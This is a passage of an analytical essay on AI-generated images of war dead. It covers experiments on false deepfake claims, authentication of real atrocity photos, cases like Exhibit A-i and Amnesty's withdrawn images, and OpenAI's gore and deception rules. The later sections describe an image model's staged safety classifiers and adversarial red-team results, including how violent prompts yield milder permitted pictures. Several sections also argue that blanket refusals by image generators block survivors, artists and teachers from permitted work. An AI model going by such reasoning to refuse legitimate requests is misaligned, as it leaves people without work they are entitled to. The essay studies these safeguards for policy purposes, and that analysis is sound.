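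In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation or a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty. Participants then rated how much they believed the story and supported the politician.

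When people had read about the scandal, either version of the false claim raised support by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed the politician who gave no response, compared with 32% to 34% for the politician who made a false claim. The claims swayed opponents of the politician's party as well as supporters. When people had watched the scandal on video, the claim raised support in only one of four tests, which used the appeal to loyalty in November 2022, just after an election.

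The evidence that the lies changed what people believed is weaker. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal, so some participants may have believed the story and excused the politician anyway. In the last experiment, which asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

These results apply to war only loosely. The scandals were offensive remarks, which voters can forgive more easily than the killing of children. The videos showed well-known people speaking, whereas a photograph of graves shows nobody a foreign viewer could recognise. The experiments did not test still photographs. They also took place before most people had used an image generator, so video probably seems less trustworthy now. On the other hand, wartime loyalty may be stronger than party loyalty, and the appeal to loyalty was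 the only one that worked against video.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the test with genuine pictures of war dead. Researchers could fairly easily show people a verified photograph and vary whether an official denies responsibility, calls the picture AI-generated or says nothing. Another group could first see an exposed fake of the same event, to test whether cases like the Kahrizak morgue weaken belief in the genuine record.

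### What proof costs

Investigators can usually establish that a real killing happened, but it takes a lot of work. For Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, researchers analysed 28 videos and 30 photographs from Minab and hired an independent forensic pathologist. They interviewed three people outside Iran who knew the town or the school. They could not speak directly to witnesses or families, because Iran had shut down the internet on the day of the strike.

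The research group Forensic Architecture built a digital model of the school, including the decorations on the classroom walls, using pictures from the school's website taken at book fairs and Mother's Day ceremonies. Some of the pictures were taken in January and showed children who died weeks later. The group checked every room for a hidden military use and found none. It also used satellite images to show that the building had been a school for more than a decade.

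Most of this work would have been necessary without AI, since investigators still had to establish who fired the missile and who died. AI adds the work of defending evidence that should have needed no defence, which often falls on people with little time or safety, such as Ismail in Gaza or the families in Minab. News archives bear some of the burden too. ANP probably lost genuine pictures of Iran when it removed suspect ones in bulk.

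The details that would authenticate a picture can also identify the person who took it. Vahid Online, an Iranian activist who publishes protest footage, posted some of the Kahrizak videos. He told Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* that his source had received them from a friend. Someone who filmed rows of dead protesters in a state morgue had good reason to stay anonymous, though a sceptic could fairly call this a weak chain of evidence. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps that encrypt footage and let the witness decide who sees the identifying data. Signed proof of a photograph's origin could also help, if it doesn't expose the photographer.

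Courts have produced less evidence on this problem than investigators have, and no published war-crimes judgment seems to have depended on a claim that a photograph was AI-generated. The European convictions for degrading the dead relied heavily on photographs that the accused had posted on Facebook. A defendant today could say that someone had generated such a picture to frame him, but prosecutors could respond with data from his phone, records of his account or testimony from people who were there, and judges have months to weigh the response. The greater danger is probably that evidence never reaches a court because a witness deletes it or an archive removes it.

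### Denial before AI

Governments denied atrocities long before AI could generate images. Russia claimed in 2022 that the bodies in Bucha were staged. In 2017 the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". Ethiopia cut communications during the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, probably in part to hide atrocities. Invented atrocities have also discredited true reports, as when the "corpse factory" story made people doubt early news of the Holocaust.

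Even at Minab, much of the denial did not involve AI. An Indian X user said that a photograph of the graves showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Others said that a genuine video of the attack came from Peshawar in Pakistan, a claim that DW refuted. Trump first blamed Iran. In June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us", saying that missiles had been flying everywhere. He did not suggest that the images might be AI-generated until July. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno also found that a false claim of misinformation did not win significantly more support than a simple denial.

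Alimardani and Rigot accept that denial is old, but argue that AI has made it available to everyone. Governments once had to cut networks or seize footage, but now anyone can post a fake or call a real picture AI. They add that a lie can work even if checking later exposes it, as long as it creates "an interval of doubt" while people are forming their first opinion. That seems plausible, but the evidence consists of individual cases, and many Iranians who doubted reports of civilian deaths in June 2025 did so because their government had lied to them for decades.

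AI makes a denial harder to refute. If someone says that a video comes from Peshawar, others can check this by looking for the earlier video. But a claim that a photograph is AI-generated gives them no earlier image to look for, so the photographer has to prove that the picture is real. Kouchari tried to do this with his original files, but it did not end the dispute.

An image generator's refusals can do little about such accusations, because people can call a photograph fake without making a new picture. Someone did have to make the images of the staged flood and the bloody streets of Tehran, so a refusal could have made them harder to produce, though not impossible.

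## Honest uses and the cost of refusing them

Refusals also affect people who don't want to deceive anyone. How much a refusal hinders them depends on what they need from the picture. If they can do without photorealism, a real place or visible death, they can often accept a picture that leaves it out.

### What each use needs

A director can plan where the camera, actors and bodies will be in a massacre scene with a rough drawing, so a storyboard loses little without photorealism. It usually needs to show the bodies, and it may need to show the real place if the crew will film there. An artist making a shot for the finished film may need photorealism, the real place and the bodies. Cinema audiences know they are watching fiction, but anyone can post a single frame without that context. Game designers are in a similar position, though many invent their towns or choose a stylised look, which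 removes the need for a real place or for photorealism.

A history teacher needs images that show the real place, and the images need to show death if the lesson is about the human toll of a battle. Photorealism adds little. For a lesson on Stalingrad, real photographs teach more than synthetic ones, and a drawing can show what no photographer recorded.

Art about war often needs to identify the place and show the dead. Picasso named *Guernica* after a Basque town bombed in 1937 and painted a mother holding her dead child, and nobody could mistake the painting for a photograph. Memorials often don't need to show bodies, and they have a particular reason to avoid invented faces because they exist to remember actual people.

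Medical training is the clearest case for photorealism. A trainee medic has to recognise a wound by its colour, depth and bleeding, which a cartoon can't teach. Some exercises also need dead casualties, because trainees must decide whom to treat first, but setting the scene in a named city adds nothing to the training. Soldiers rehearsing an operation may need to see the real streets, though they rarely need corpses in them. Armed forces can also use synthetic pictures to train software. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites research on training software to detect drones and active shooters, which needs realistic pictures but presumably not dead bodies.

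Testimony about an unrecorded killing must include the place and the death, because they are what the witness is describing. The dispute is over photorealism, and two projects from April 2023 show why it matters.

### Exhibit A-i

From 2012, Australia sent asylum seekers who had arrived by boat to detention centres on Nauru and Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Few journalists could get in, and detainees were not allowed mobile phones at first, as Whiteman reports in *These images aren't real*. The law firm Maurice Blackburn recorded more than 300 hours of interviews with former detainees for a lawsuit against the government. The firm dropped the case after Australia's High Court ruled in 2021 that indefinite immigration detention was lawful.

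The firm would normally have thrown the files away after seven years, but its clients wanted people to hear their stories. So it published 32 of their statements with 134 AI-generated images as "Exhibit A-i", in a book, on a website and at a museum in Melbourne. The project is about detention, not war, but some of the images show deaths that no camera recorded. One witness described seeing a man set himself on fire, and the image shows a burning body face down on gravel.

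An advertising agency, Howatson+Company, made the images. It typed keywords from an important passage in a statement into Midjourney to get a first draft. A designer then revised the draft with the witness, spending up to a week on each person's images. Witnesses corrected the colour of the tents, the island's plants and the expressions on the guards' faces. The agency said in an interview with Martin (2023), published as *Exhibit A-i*, that a lawyer the witnesses knew sat with them and that trauma specialists were on call.

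The work was still painful for "Arina", who had spent 15 months on Nauru. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports that she cried for two hours after seeing the first drafts and had trouble sleeping during the project, but decided that her story needed the images.

It is unclear how accurate the images were. Saman, who spent nine months on Manus, told Whiteman that his images came "very, very, very close to reality". Brian Cassey, a photojournalist who had photographed asylum seekers there three times, told Inside Imaging that they were "nothing like it". He thought the setting of one picture, which showed a man hanging from a tree, looked like misty North America or Europe. Both men could be right, since a witness can correct only the details he remembers.

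Checking a picture with a witness could also alter the memory that the picture is meant to preserve. Kim Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, told Whiteman that doctored photographs can change how people remember a public event, even when they are warned that the photographs are edited. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens to witnesses who help make an image. Anyone reconstructing a killing should therefore record the testimony first, as Maurice Blackburn did, particularly if the witness may later appear in court.

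The firm disclosed that AI had made the images, but it labelled them poorly. They carried no visible mark, and a disclaimer appeared on the website only after Inside Imaging had questioned the agency about ethics. The agency had consulted photojournalists to give the images the composition and quality of real photography. In its award entry on Love the Work (2023), it called them the "first visual evidence" of what survivors had experienced and said that editorial picture libraries now held them alongside real photojournalism. But the images were not evidence in the way a photograph is. They were also not the first pictures, since the detainee Behrouz Boochani had secretly filmed a 2017 documentary on Manus with a phone.

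The confusion soon spread to the press. *The Guardian* identified the images as AI-generated but also called them "photographs" in its captions and put a camera icon beneath each one. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, told ABA Journal that leaving the images themselves unmarked was a mistake. He also worried that such projects make it easier to dismiss real photographs.

The project drew wide coverage, and the firm presented the book to Australia's immigration minister. A government spokesperson told CNN that the policy had not changed. *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography* (Havlin, 2023) reports that the jury at the D&AD design awards refused to treat the images as documentary photography and shortlisted them as conceptual photography instead. Jess Crombie, a lecturer in communications ethics, told Havlin that the process matters more than the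 finished picture, because people who had lived through detention made the editorial decisions. That is a good reason to respect the project, but it doesn't help someone who sees one of the images without the book.

Matthew Abbott, another photojournalist who had worked on Manus, said that illustrations had moved him just as much and that viewers understand what they are. The firm chose AI over commissioned artists to give the refugees more control, but an image generator can also make drawings, which they could have corrected in the same way. The project could have kept its main strength without photorealism, although drawings might have attracted less press coverage.

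### Amnesty's images of Colombia

Later that April, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted three AI-generated images of police brutality on Twitter to mark two years since mass protests in Colombia, Baker writes in *Amnesty International removes AI generated images after criticism*. One showed riot police gripping a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. A note stated that AI had made the images.

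Amnesty had a serious reason for not using photographs. In a statement quoted in USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*, it said that protesters who had shown their faces were still in danger and that some faced prosecution. It had consulted partner organisations in Colombia about the risk. It had also used vivid colours and left imperfections in the images so that nobody would mistake them for photographs. However, Deccan Herald (2023) pointed out that the flag's colours were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were out of date. Mistakes like these make an illustration inaccurate without helping viewers recognise it as an illustration.

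TechSpot reported that Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, called Amnesty's AI-generated images an insult to colleagues who had risked their safety to cover the protests. Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, said there were better ways to make people anonymous. *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*, in Irish Legal News, reported that his organisation had spent five years talking to activists and journalists whose real footage others dismissed as fake. Amnesty removed the images and said it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims.

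Amnesty withdrew its images, while Maurice Blackburn kept its own. The biggest difference between the cases is whether the organisation had an alternative. Photographers had covered the Colombian protests, and Amnesty could have blurred the faces in their pictures. Very few pictures existed of daily life in the Australian camps, and even fewer of the alleged violence. Labelling doesn't explain the different outcomes, because Amnesty's images were more clearly marked.

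The images in Exhibit A-i were also based on statements from people who then corrected the images, while the wrong flag suggests that no Colombian protester checked Amnesty's. Amnesty had more to lose than Maurice Blackburn, which was campaigning for its clients. Amnesty publishes evidence that governments want to discredit, and an invented picture under its name gives them an excuse to doubt the rest.

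### Invented photographs of the Holocaust

Holocaust memorials object to invented images more than 80 years after the camps closed. Their objections are a good test of whether invention becomes safer with time, as many people would expect.

In 2025 a Facebook page called "90's History" copied murdered people's names, dates and life stories from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and added AI-generated portraits. The memorial called this a "profound act of disrespect", according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). Other posts invented the victim too. One showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died in Auschwitz. CP24 (2025) reports that no such victim existed and that people were making these posts for money. When the memorial complained, Facebook's owner, Meta, answered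 that the content broke none of its rules, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*.

Attaching an invented face to a real victim's name wrongs that person and replaces what may be the only real portrait. Inventing a victim, such as Hannelore Kaufmann, wrongs no particular dead person, but it damages the historical record because Holocaust deniers can truthfully say she never lived.

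In January 2026, some 40 German memorials, archives and museums objected to AI-generated images of invented reunions between prisoners and their liberators and of crying children behind barbed wire. Their open letter, which Arolsen Archives published in full, blamed content farms seeking clicks and people trying to blur the distinction between victims and perpetrators. According to CBS News (2026), in *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day*, Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation behind the Buchenwald memorial, pointed to pictures of "well-fed prisoners" that make the camps seem mild. Most of the images the memorials describe show no death, so a ban on war-death images would not cover them.

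The letter asked platforms to label AI-generated content without exception, remove unlabelled posts and stop paying the accounts that spread distortions. But it also said that historical education can use AI effectively.

Some dangers fade with time. Almost nobody is still searching for a relative who disappeared in 1943, and a fake picture of a camp is unlikely to provoke an immediate attack. But as survivors die, fewer people can say from memory that a scene is false, and the public depends more on photographs and documents. The memorials say that viewers increasingly question even authentic ones. They offer no measurements, and organised denial makes the Holocaust unusually vulnerable, but the same argument applies to Stalingrad and other battles that people photographed. The invention of photography is therefore probably a more useful dividing line than the age of the event. A photorealistic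 picture of the dead at Hastings in 1066 may get the armour wrong, but nobody will mistake it for a real photograph of the battle.

### Whether viewers feel or give less

Experiments suggest that photorealistic images often don't move people to help once viewers know or suspect that AI made them, so charities may have less reason to accept these drawbacks. None of the experiments used pictures of war dead, so the evidence is indirect.

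The most detailed evidence comes from *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. In the largest, participants read an appeal for climate action alone, with a realistic AI-generated picture of a disaster, or with the same picture labelled as AI-made. They then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices on a seven-point scale.

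| What participants saw | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Unlabelled picture, suspected to be AI or unsure | 4.3 |
| Picture labelled as AI-made | 4.6 |

The picture raised fear, sadness and guilt by about the same amount in all three groups that saw it, but trust in the sender fell among people who suspected AI and among those who saw the label. Only the drop to 4.3 was statistically significant.

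That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not choose who became suspicious, and people who distrust pictures may also be less willing to make sacrifices. A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw the unlabelled picture, whether or not they became suspicious. By a rough calculation, they averaged about 4.5, so the label itself seems to have done no harm. In the two smaller experiments, schematic pictures persuaded people about as well as realistic ones and provoked somewhat less resistance.

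Studies of charity appeals mostly find that people respond less well when they know an image is AI-generated. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, found that people intended to give less when they knew AI had generated a child's face, partly because they felt less empathy. MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding* summarises a 2026 study by Zhao, Zhou and Chen, in which a note saying that AI had made the image reduced clicks on a Facebook appeal by about 25%. But the loss of donations in that study disappeared when a charity said it used AI to save money and help more children. Arango and colleagues also found that charities could benefit from stressing an ethical motive, and that AI images did about as well as real ones under extraordinary circumstances. A project like Exhibit A-i might count as such a circumstance.

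It is less certain that AI labels also weaken viewers' emotional response. In experiments described in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026), people who believed that AI had made an artwork felt less awe and, as a result, less empathy for the people in it. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that labels on pictures of faces did not change a brain response linked to emotion. Together with the climate experiments, this suggests that labels weaken trust more than feeling, though the EEG study used pictures of faces, which are much milder than pictures of corpses.

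Suspicion of AI images can also hurt news outlets that publish real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. A charity that publishes AI images of suffering may therefore harm photographers who document real suffering.

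### What humanitarian organisations permit

Organisations that sign the code of conduct from NetHope, a technology network for aid organisations, commit not to publish photorealistic AI images of vulnerable groups, including in fundraising. Jumbert, who quotes the code in *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering*, found that most of the aid workers she spoke to intended never to use artificial images, because their organisations depend on being believed. The code does not rule out drawings. If the law firm had signed it, the code would probably have ruled out the photorealistic images of people in detention in Exhibit A-i.

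Practice is looser than these intentions suggest. The University of East Anglia collected 171 AI-generated images from 17 major organisations, including Amnesty, Plan International and the World Wildlife Fund. Bond, a British network of development organisations, reports in *Artificial authenticity* (2026) that the 17 had disclosed the use of AI for 85% of the images. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 400 public comments were about the cause, and the rest mostly discussed whether the images were real or how well AI had made them. People who comment aren't typical viewers, but a charity would still want the comments on its appeal to be about the cause. Bond advises moving away from photorealism and letting the communities shown approve the final images.

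The reason aid organisations give most readily for using AI is that it protects people's identity, but AI is not always needed for that. *The AI Dilemma* (Jumbert, 2024) describes a Norwegian charity, A Drop in the Ocean, which used an AI-generated close-up of a refugee girl "to protect the real children". The charity's ordinary photographs already protected refugees by showing them from behind or at a distance, but AI gave it a face to attract donors.

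### The case for free expression

Artists have long shown the dead of war, and some of the best-known war art is brutal. Goya's *Disasters of War*, etched during and after Napoleon's occupation of Spain, includes mutilated corpses hung on a tree. A company that refused every request for such images would rule out a subject that museums show to schoolchildren. The right to free expression mainly limits governments, so a company may legally refuse. But when people make billions of images a week with a few companies' tools, those companies' rules strongly affect what ordinary people can depict.

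Refusals also harm some people more than others. A film studio can hire an artist if a generator refuses its request, but a survivor who wants to show what happened in her street may have no other way to do it. A generator that considers only the subject of an image would refuse her request just as it would a propagandist's.

Images of war can also mislead by leaving out the dead. Audits have found that AI-generated pictures of war often omit death and injury, and news editors have long faced the same complaint. In May 2024, an AI-generated image of endless tents with the words "All Eyes on Rafah" spread across social media during the war in Gaza. UTS (2024) reports that critics said it sanitised the horrors and asked why people shared it more readily than photographs that Palestinians had risked their lives to take. The image may still have drawn attention to Rafah. But if generators can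 make only pictures like this one, people who rely on them will see refugees but none of the dead.

These arguments justify allowing the subject, but they do much less to justify photorealism. Goya and Picasso managed without it, and most users who want to mourn or protest can too. But some artists have a reason to want it. In 2023 the photojournalist Michael Christopher Brown released "90 Miles", a series of photorealistic AI images of Cubans fleeing to Florida, with a notice in capitals that the imagery was not real. The photographer James Whitlow Delano defended it as historical fiction. According to Inside Imaging, another photographer, Paul Nicklen, wrote that he had been "sucked into this" and should have read the caption. If a professional can miss a notice in capitals, many ordinary viewers will too, and the picture may reach them without the notice.

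Refusing to make photorealistic images of the dead in a current war therefore limits artists somewhat, but most of them can still make their point in another style. Refusing to show the same scene even as a painting limits them far more and prevents much less deception, as long as the generator also refuses to turn the painting into a photorealistic image.

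## What the companies' rules say and how they are enforced

Whether an artist can get a painting of a massacre from an image generator depends on the company's rules and how its software applies them. OpenAI's usage policies cover what customers may do with its products, its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the system card for an image model describes the checks around that model and how they performed in tests. The usage policies have no rule on pictures of war, so an image of war deaths falls under more general rules about gore, deception and real people.

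### The case for fewer refusals

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, supported letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". Soon afterwards the company built a new image generator into ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the generator's rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

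One of Jang's reasons was that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses nobody at the company had imagined. Jang also argued that people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against the worst misuse anyone can think of, and that people tend to overlook the downsides of a strict rule because nobody sees the pictures it prevented.

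The argument about everyday pleasures doesn't help much with images of war deaths. Jang's example was memes, which many people enjoy and few misuse. Few people want photorealistic pictures of dead civilians for enjoyment, and the misuse of such pictures is well documented. The point about unseen harm from refusals is stronger. Fact-checkers write about a fake picture of a funeral when it spreads, but probably nobody hears about it when a generator refuses a survivor's request to show what happened in her street.

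Jang described how OpenAI had applied this approach to public figures, offensive content, hate symbols and minors, but did not discuss gore or war. For public figures, OpenAI created a list that anyone could join to stop its models from depicting them. The dead cannot join such a list. Relatives could perhaps add them, but a family searching for a missing son is unlikely to think of it, and an invented victim has no relatives to do it.

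The treatment of hate symbols fits war-death images better. OpenAI decided against banning swastikas completely, because they also appear in educational pictures, and worked on better ways to recognise harmful uses. A company could treat pictures of the dead at Stalingrad the same way, but harmful uses would be harder to recognise. The harmful use of a swastika often shows in the picture itself, for instance in a poster that glorifies it, while a photorealistic picture of dead civilians can look exactly the same whether the user wants it for a lesson or a hoax.

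An approach based on harm can be stricter in some cases than one based on gore. For example, it gives a reason to refuse a photorealistic picture of covered bodies in a current war, which a gore rule would allow.

### The gore rule and its exceptions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October 27 version, states that models should not produce "extreme gore", with exceptions for science, history, news, art and "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule covers text, sound and pictures. OpenAI can adjust it for a particular product or group of users, such as teenagers, but neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. The company was looking into ways to let people generate gore in "age-appropriate contexts".

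The rule does not define "extreme gore", and its worked examples are all about sex, so it is unclear whether the term covers a corpse with one visible wound or only a dismembered one.

The exceptions make good sense for text, since a reporter may need help describing a massacre and a historian may need a frank account of a siege. The news exception is odd for pictures, because few honest journalists would ask for a synthetic news photograph, but a propagandist would. OpenAI presumably wrote the exception with text in mind. A sensible reading would allow help with reporting on real events, including illustrations that nobody could mistake for photographs, but not fake news photographs.

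The historical exception covers the gore in a picture of the dead at Stalingrad but leaves open whether the picture may look like a photograph. The artistic exception covers a painting of a massacre and probably a film storyboard.

A model usually can't verify the context that these exceptions depend on. In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to help. This makes some sense, since a dishonest user can easily claim a legitimate purpose such as teaching. But it means that models have to decide most cases by the content of the picture.

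Under another rule, models should carry out limited transformations of material the user supplies, such as translation or summary, even if the result would otherwise break the rules on sensitive content. They must not add new disallowed material or "create or infer missing parts" of what the user supplied. OpenAI's examples involve text and data, but the same principle would work quite well for edits of photographs. It would let a user blur a dead soldier's face but not add wounds. It would also give a reason to refuse to sharpen a blurred picture of a body, because sharpening fills in missing parts. Filled-in detail can mislead viewers, as it did when some saw a weapon that wasn't there in the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's shooting.

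OpenAI justifies this exemption by arguing that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. That is true of a translation, but less true of pictures. A user who uploads a painting of a massacre and asks for a photorealistic version would receive a picture that looks like evidence, which they did not already have.

### Deception and real people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, mention graphic violence only in the rules that protect minors. The rules most relevant to images of war deaths concern deception. Customers may not use OpenAI's services "to manipulate or deceive people", and the examples include "deceit" and "fraud". Customers also may not use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

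The ban on deception fits fabricated atrocity images closely. It applies even when the picture contains little blood, and it allows the teacher to use one as long as the class knows it is fabricated. But the user breaks this rule by presenting the picture falsely, usually after generating it and on somebody else's website. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty with spam and scams, where the model's behaviour alone can't do much because the violations depend on how people use the content afterwards. The company can close the account of someone who breaks its policies, but by then the picture may have spread. Users penalised by mistake can appeal.

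The rule on likenesses would cover a faked picture of a named prisoner of war. A prisoner probably could not consent to such a picture, for the same reason that his consent to being filmed is not valid under the Geneva Conventions. The policies do not address whether a dead person has a likeness that needs consent, or who could give it. A picture of invented bodies uses nobody's likeness, so the rule does not apply to it.

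OpenAI comes closer to a rule on war scenes in its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events", and adds that such images violate its usage policies. The policies themselves don't mention places or events. If "deepfake" means a picture that someone passes off as real, the card simply applies the ban on deception to pictures of places. If it means any realistic and sensitive picture of a real place, the ban would also cover the Stalingrad lesson and many war films. The narrower reading fits the policies better, but the broader one is easier to enforce because software can detect whether a picture looks real, but not how the user will caption it.

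Customers, including armed forces, also need OpenAI's review and approval to use its services for national security purposes, which might include training army medics with realistic pictures of wounds. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some of its other restrictions after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. A film studio or a human rights organisation could in principle get war-death images this way. This resembles the AP's looser standard for other newsrooms. A survivor working alone is unlikely to get such an exemption.

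### The changes of autumn 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found that the most basic prohibitions had not changed and that the order in which models weigh instructions from OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz judged the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", so the gore rule has probably survived in some form.

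Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. War-death images would make a good difficult case. An example could compare a request for an image of the dead at Stalingrad with the same request for a city now under bombardment, and explain which features should change the answer.

The usage policies changed less. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists new or clearer wording on training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access. None of these changes concerns deception, so the bans on deceit and on likenesses that could confuse people appear to have carried over.

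OpenAI's new limits on answers about past mass attacks relate more closely to war than the autumn's other changes. OpenAI announced them on October 30 and expected to start introducing them within weeks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), when someone asks ChatGPT to reconstruct a past attack, it will restrict details about the weapons and equipment and where they came from. OpenAI will also limit comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will withhold details even if other websites have them, and that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

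These limits seem aimed at people who might copy an attacker. Neither report mentions pictures, and a picture of the dead would do little to help someone carry out an attack. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts a massacre by soldiers as a mass attack. If it does, the limits could hinder people who reconstruct unrecorded killings from testimony, because the weapon is often the best evidence of who was responsible.

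The gore rule makes exceptions for history and news, but the limits apply whatever the user's purpose. Nobody has to judge a story that can't be checked, and a liar gains nothing by claiming to be a historian. However, a real historian gets the same restricted answer. That may be acceptable for details that could help someone plan a shooting, particularly if historians can find them elsewhere, but it would be harder to defend for a painting of a battle.

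EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several conversations because the user seemed fixated on violence. Someone investigating a war crime might ask about the same killings every day for months. OpenAI would have to distinguish that person from a dangerous one, which is harder to do from single messages than from the whole history of their work.

### The checks around a request

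The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card describes the checks that enforce these rules. They run in order, and the system can stop at any of them.

1. **The request.** A language model reads the request before it reaches the image generator and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. **The supplied picture.** If the user uploads a picture, a safety classifier examines it before generation.
3. **The request and the picture together.** The system analyses the two in combination to detect malicious edits.
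4. **The finished picture.** The classifier examines the result before the user sees it and can block it.

OpenAI calls this classifier a "safety reasoning model". It can process text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the purpose of a request and the company's rules. In principle, unlike a simple blood detector, it could therefore identify a request that names a city at war or asks for the look of a news photograph.

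Checking the photograph and the request together matters most for pictures of real people. A portrait of a soldier in uniform is harmless, and a request for a head wound could come from a make-up artist, but together they might produce a fake picture of a real man's corpse. The combined check could also prevent useful edits from being refused, since a request to blur a face makes sense only with the photograph.

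The check on the finished picture is necessary because the generator invents most of the details. If a user asks for a street after a battle without mentioning any dead, the generator might add bodies or gore, which this check can catch. But it can't determine whether the event happened or account for a caption added later. The image of mourners and shrouds that people mistook for the Minab funeral contained little that a gore check would flag.

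OpenAI has also changed how it evaluates its checks, from whether a picture matches a list of forbidden categories to how likely it is to do real harm. The change follows Jang's reasoning from 2025. It should mean that fewer bloody but harmless history paintings are refused. It could also help catch bloodless fakes, but only if the people who define "harm" have considered invented events. The card also covers provenance data and an invisible watermark, which can help only after the user has the picture.

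OpenAI wrote a separate policy for images related to biological weapons as a precaution, although the two new models did not reach its threshold for high biological risk. The classifier applies this policy to everything that goes into or comes out of the generator. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for repeated misuse afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some accounts. The card describes no comparable policy for invented scenes of war. The dangers differ, but the example suggests that a company could add a narrow rule on one subject without building a new system to enforce it.

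### What the violence and gore results measure

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it designed to produce forbidden pictures. It compared the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with the previous release. The results for violence and gore were as follows.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 83.1% | 85.9% | 81.6% |
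| Blocked | 16.3% | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |

Most attempts to get a forbidden violent picture therefore ended with a permitted picture, not a refusal. By contrast, Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the system blocked 89.1%. A likely reason is that a generator can roughly meet a violent request with a milder scene, by leaving out the wound or showing the moment after the explosion, but has less room to do this with a pornographic request.

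Generating a milder picture of war deaths than the user asked for can be worse than refusing. If a user asks for mutilated bodies outside a named railway station and gets a photorealistic row of covered bodies, a check for gore would count the picture as safe, but the user could still post it as evidence of a massacre. It might also be easier to share, because social media platforms and users tolerate covered bodies better than open wounds. The published percentages do not show how often this happened, or whether any of the prompts concerned a war.

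Probably very few unsafe pictures got through in the test. OpenAI does not give the number of violence prompts, but the smallest number that fits all nine percentages in the table is 467. With that many prompts, three unsafe pictures from Sunburst and nine from Flare would have got through. An estimate based on three cases is rough, and the true rate for such prompts could easily be twice as high, so the test does not establish that Sunburst is three times as safe as Flare. There was also no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one in unsafe pictures shown in any category.

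The percentages also do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI chose prompts meant to break its rules, which are presumably much rarer among ordinary requests. An automated system labelled the results, and OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors. Mislabelling only a few pictures would noticeably change a rate as low as 0.64%.

OpenAI also sorted its prompts into categories such as hate, extremism, self-harm and politics. None of the categories specifically covers invented events in real wars, so a picture of invented civilians lying dead in a real street could fall under violence, politics or no category at all. The closest is a mixed category that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" along with religious satire and other subjects. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that category, and Flare for 1.53%.

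Every prompt in the test was meant to break the rules, so the results also don't measure how often the system blocks a teacher or a painter by mistake. The figures in the card would look excellent even if the system refused every picture of a battle. To measure mistaken blocks, OpenAI would have to run permitted requests through the same checks and publish the share that the system blocked.

### An audit of requests about Ukraine

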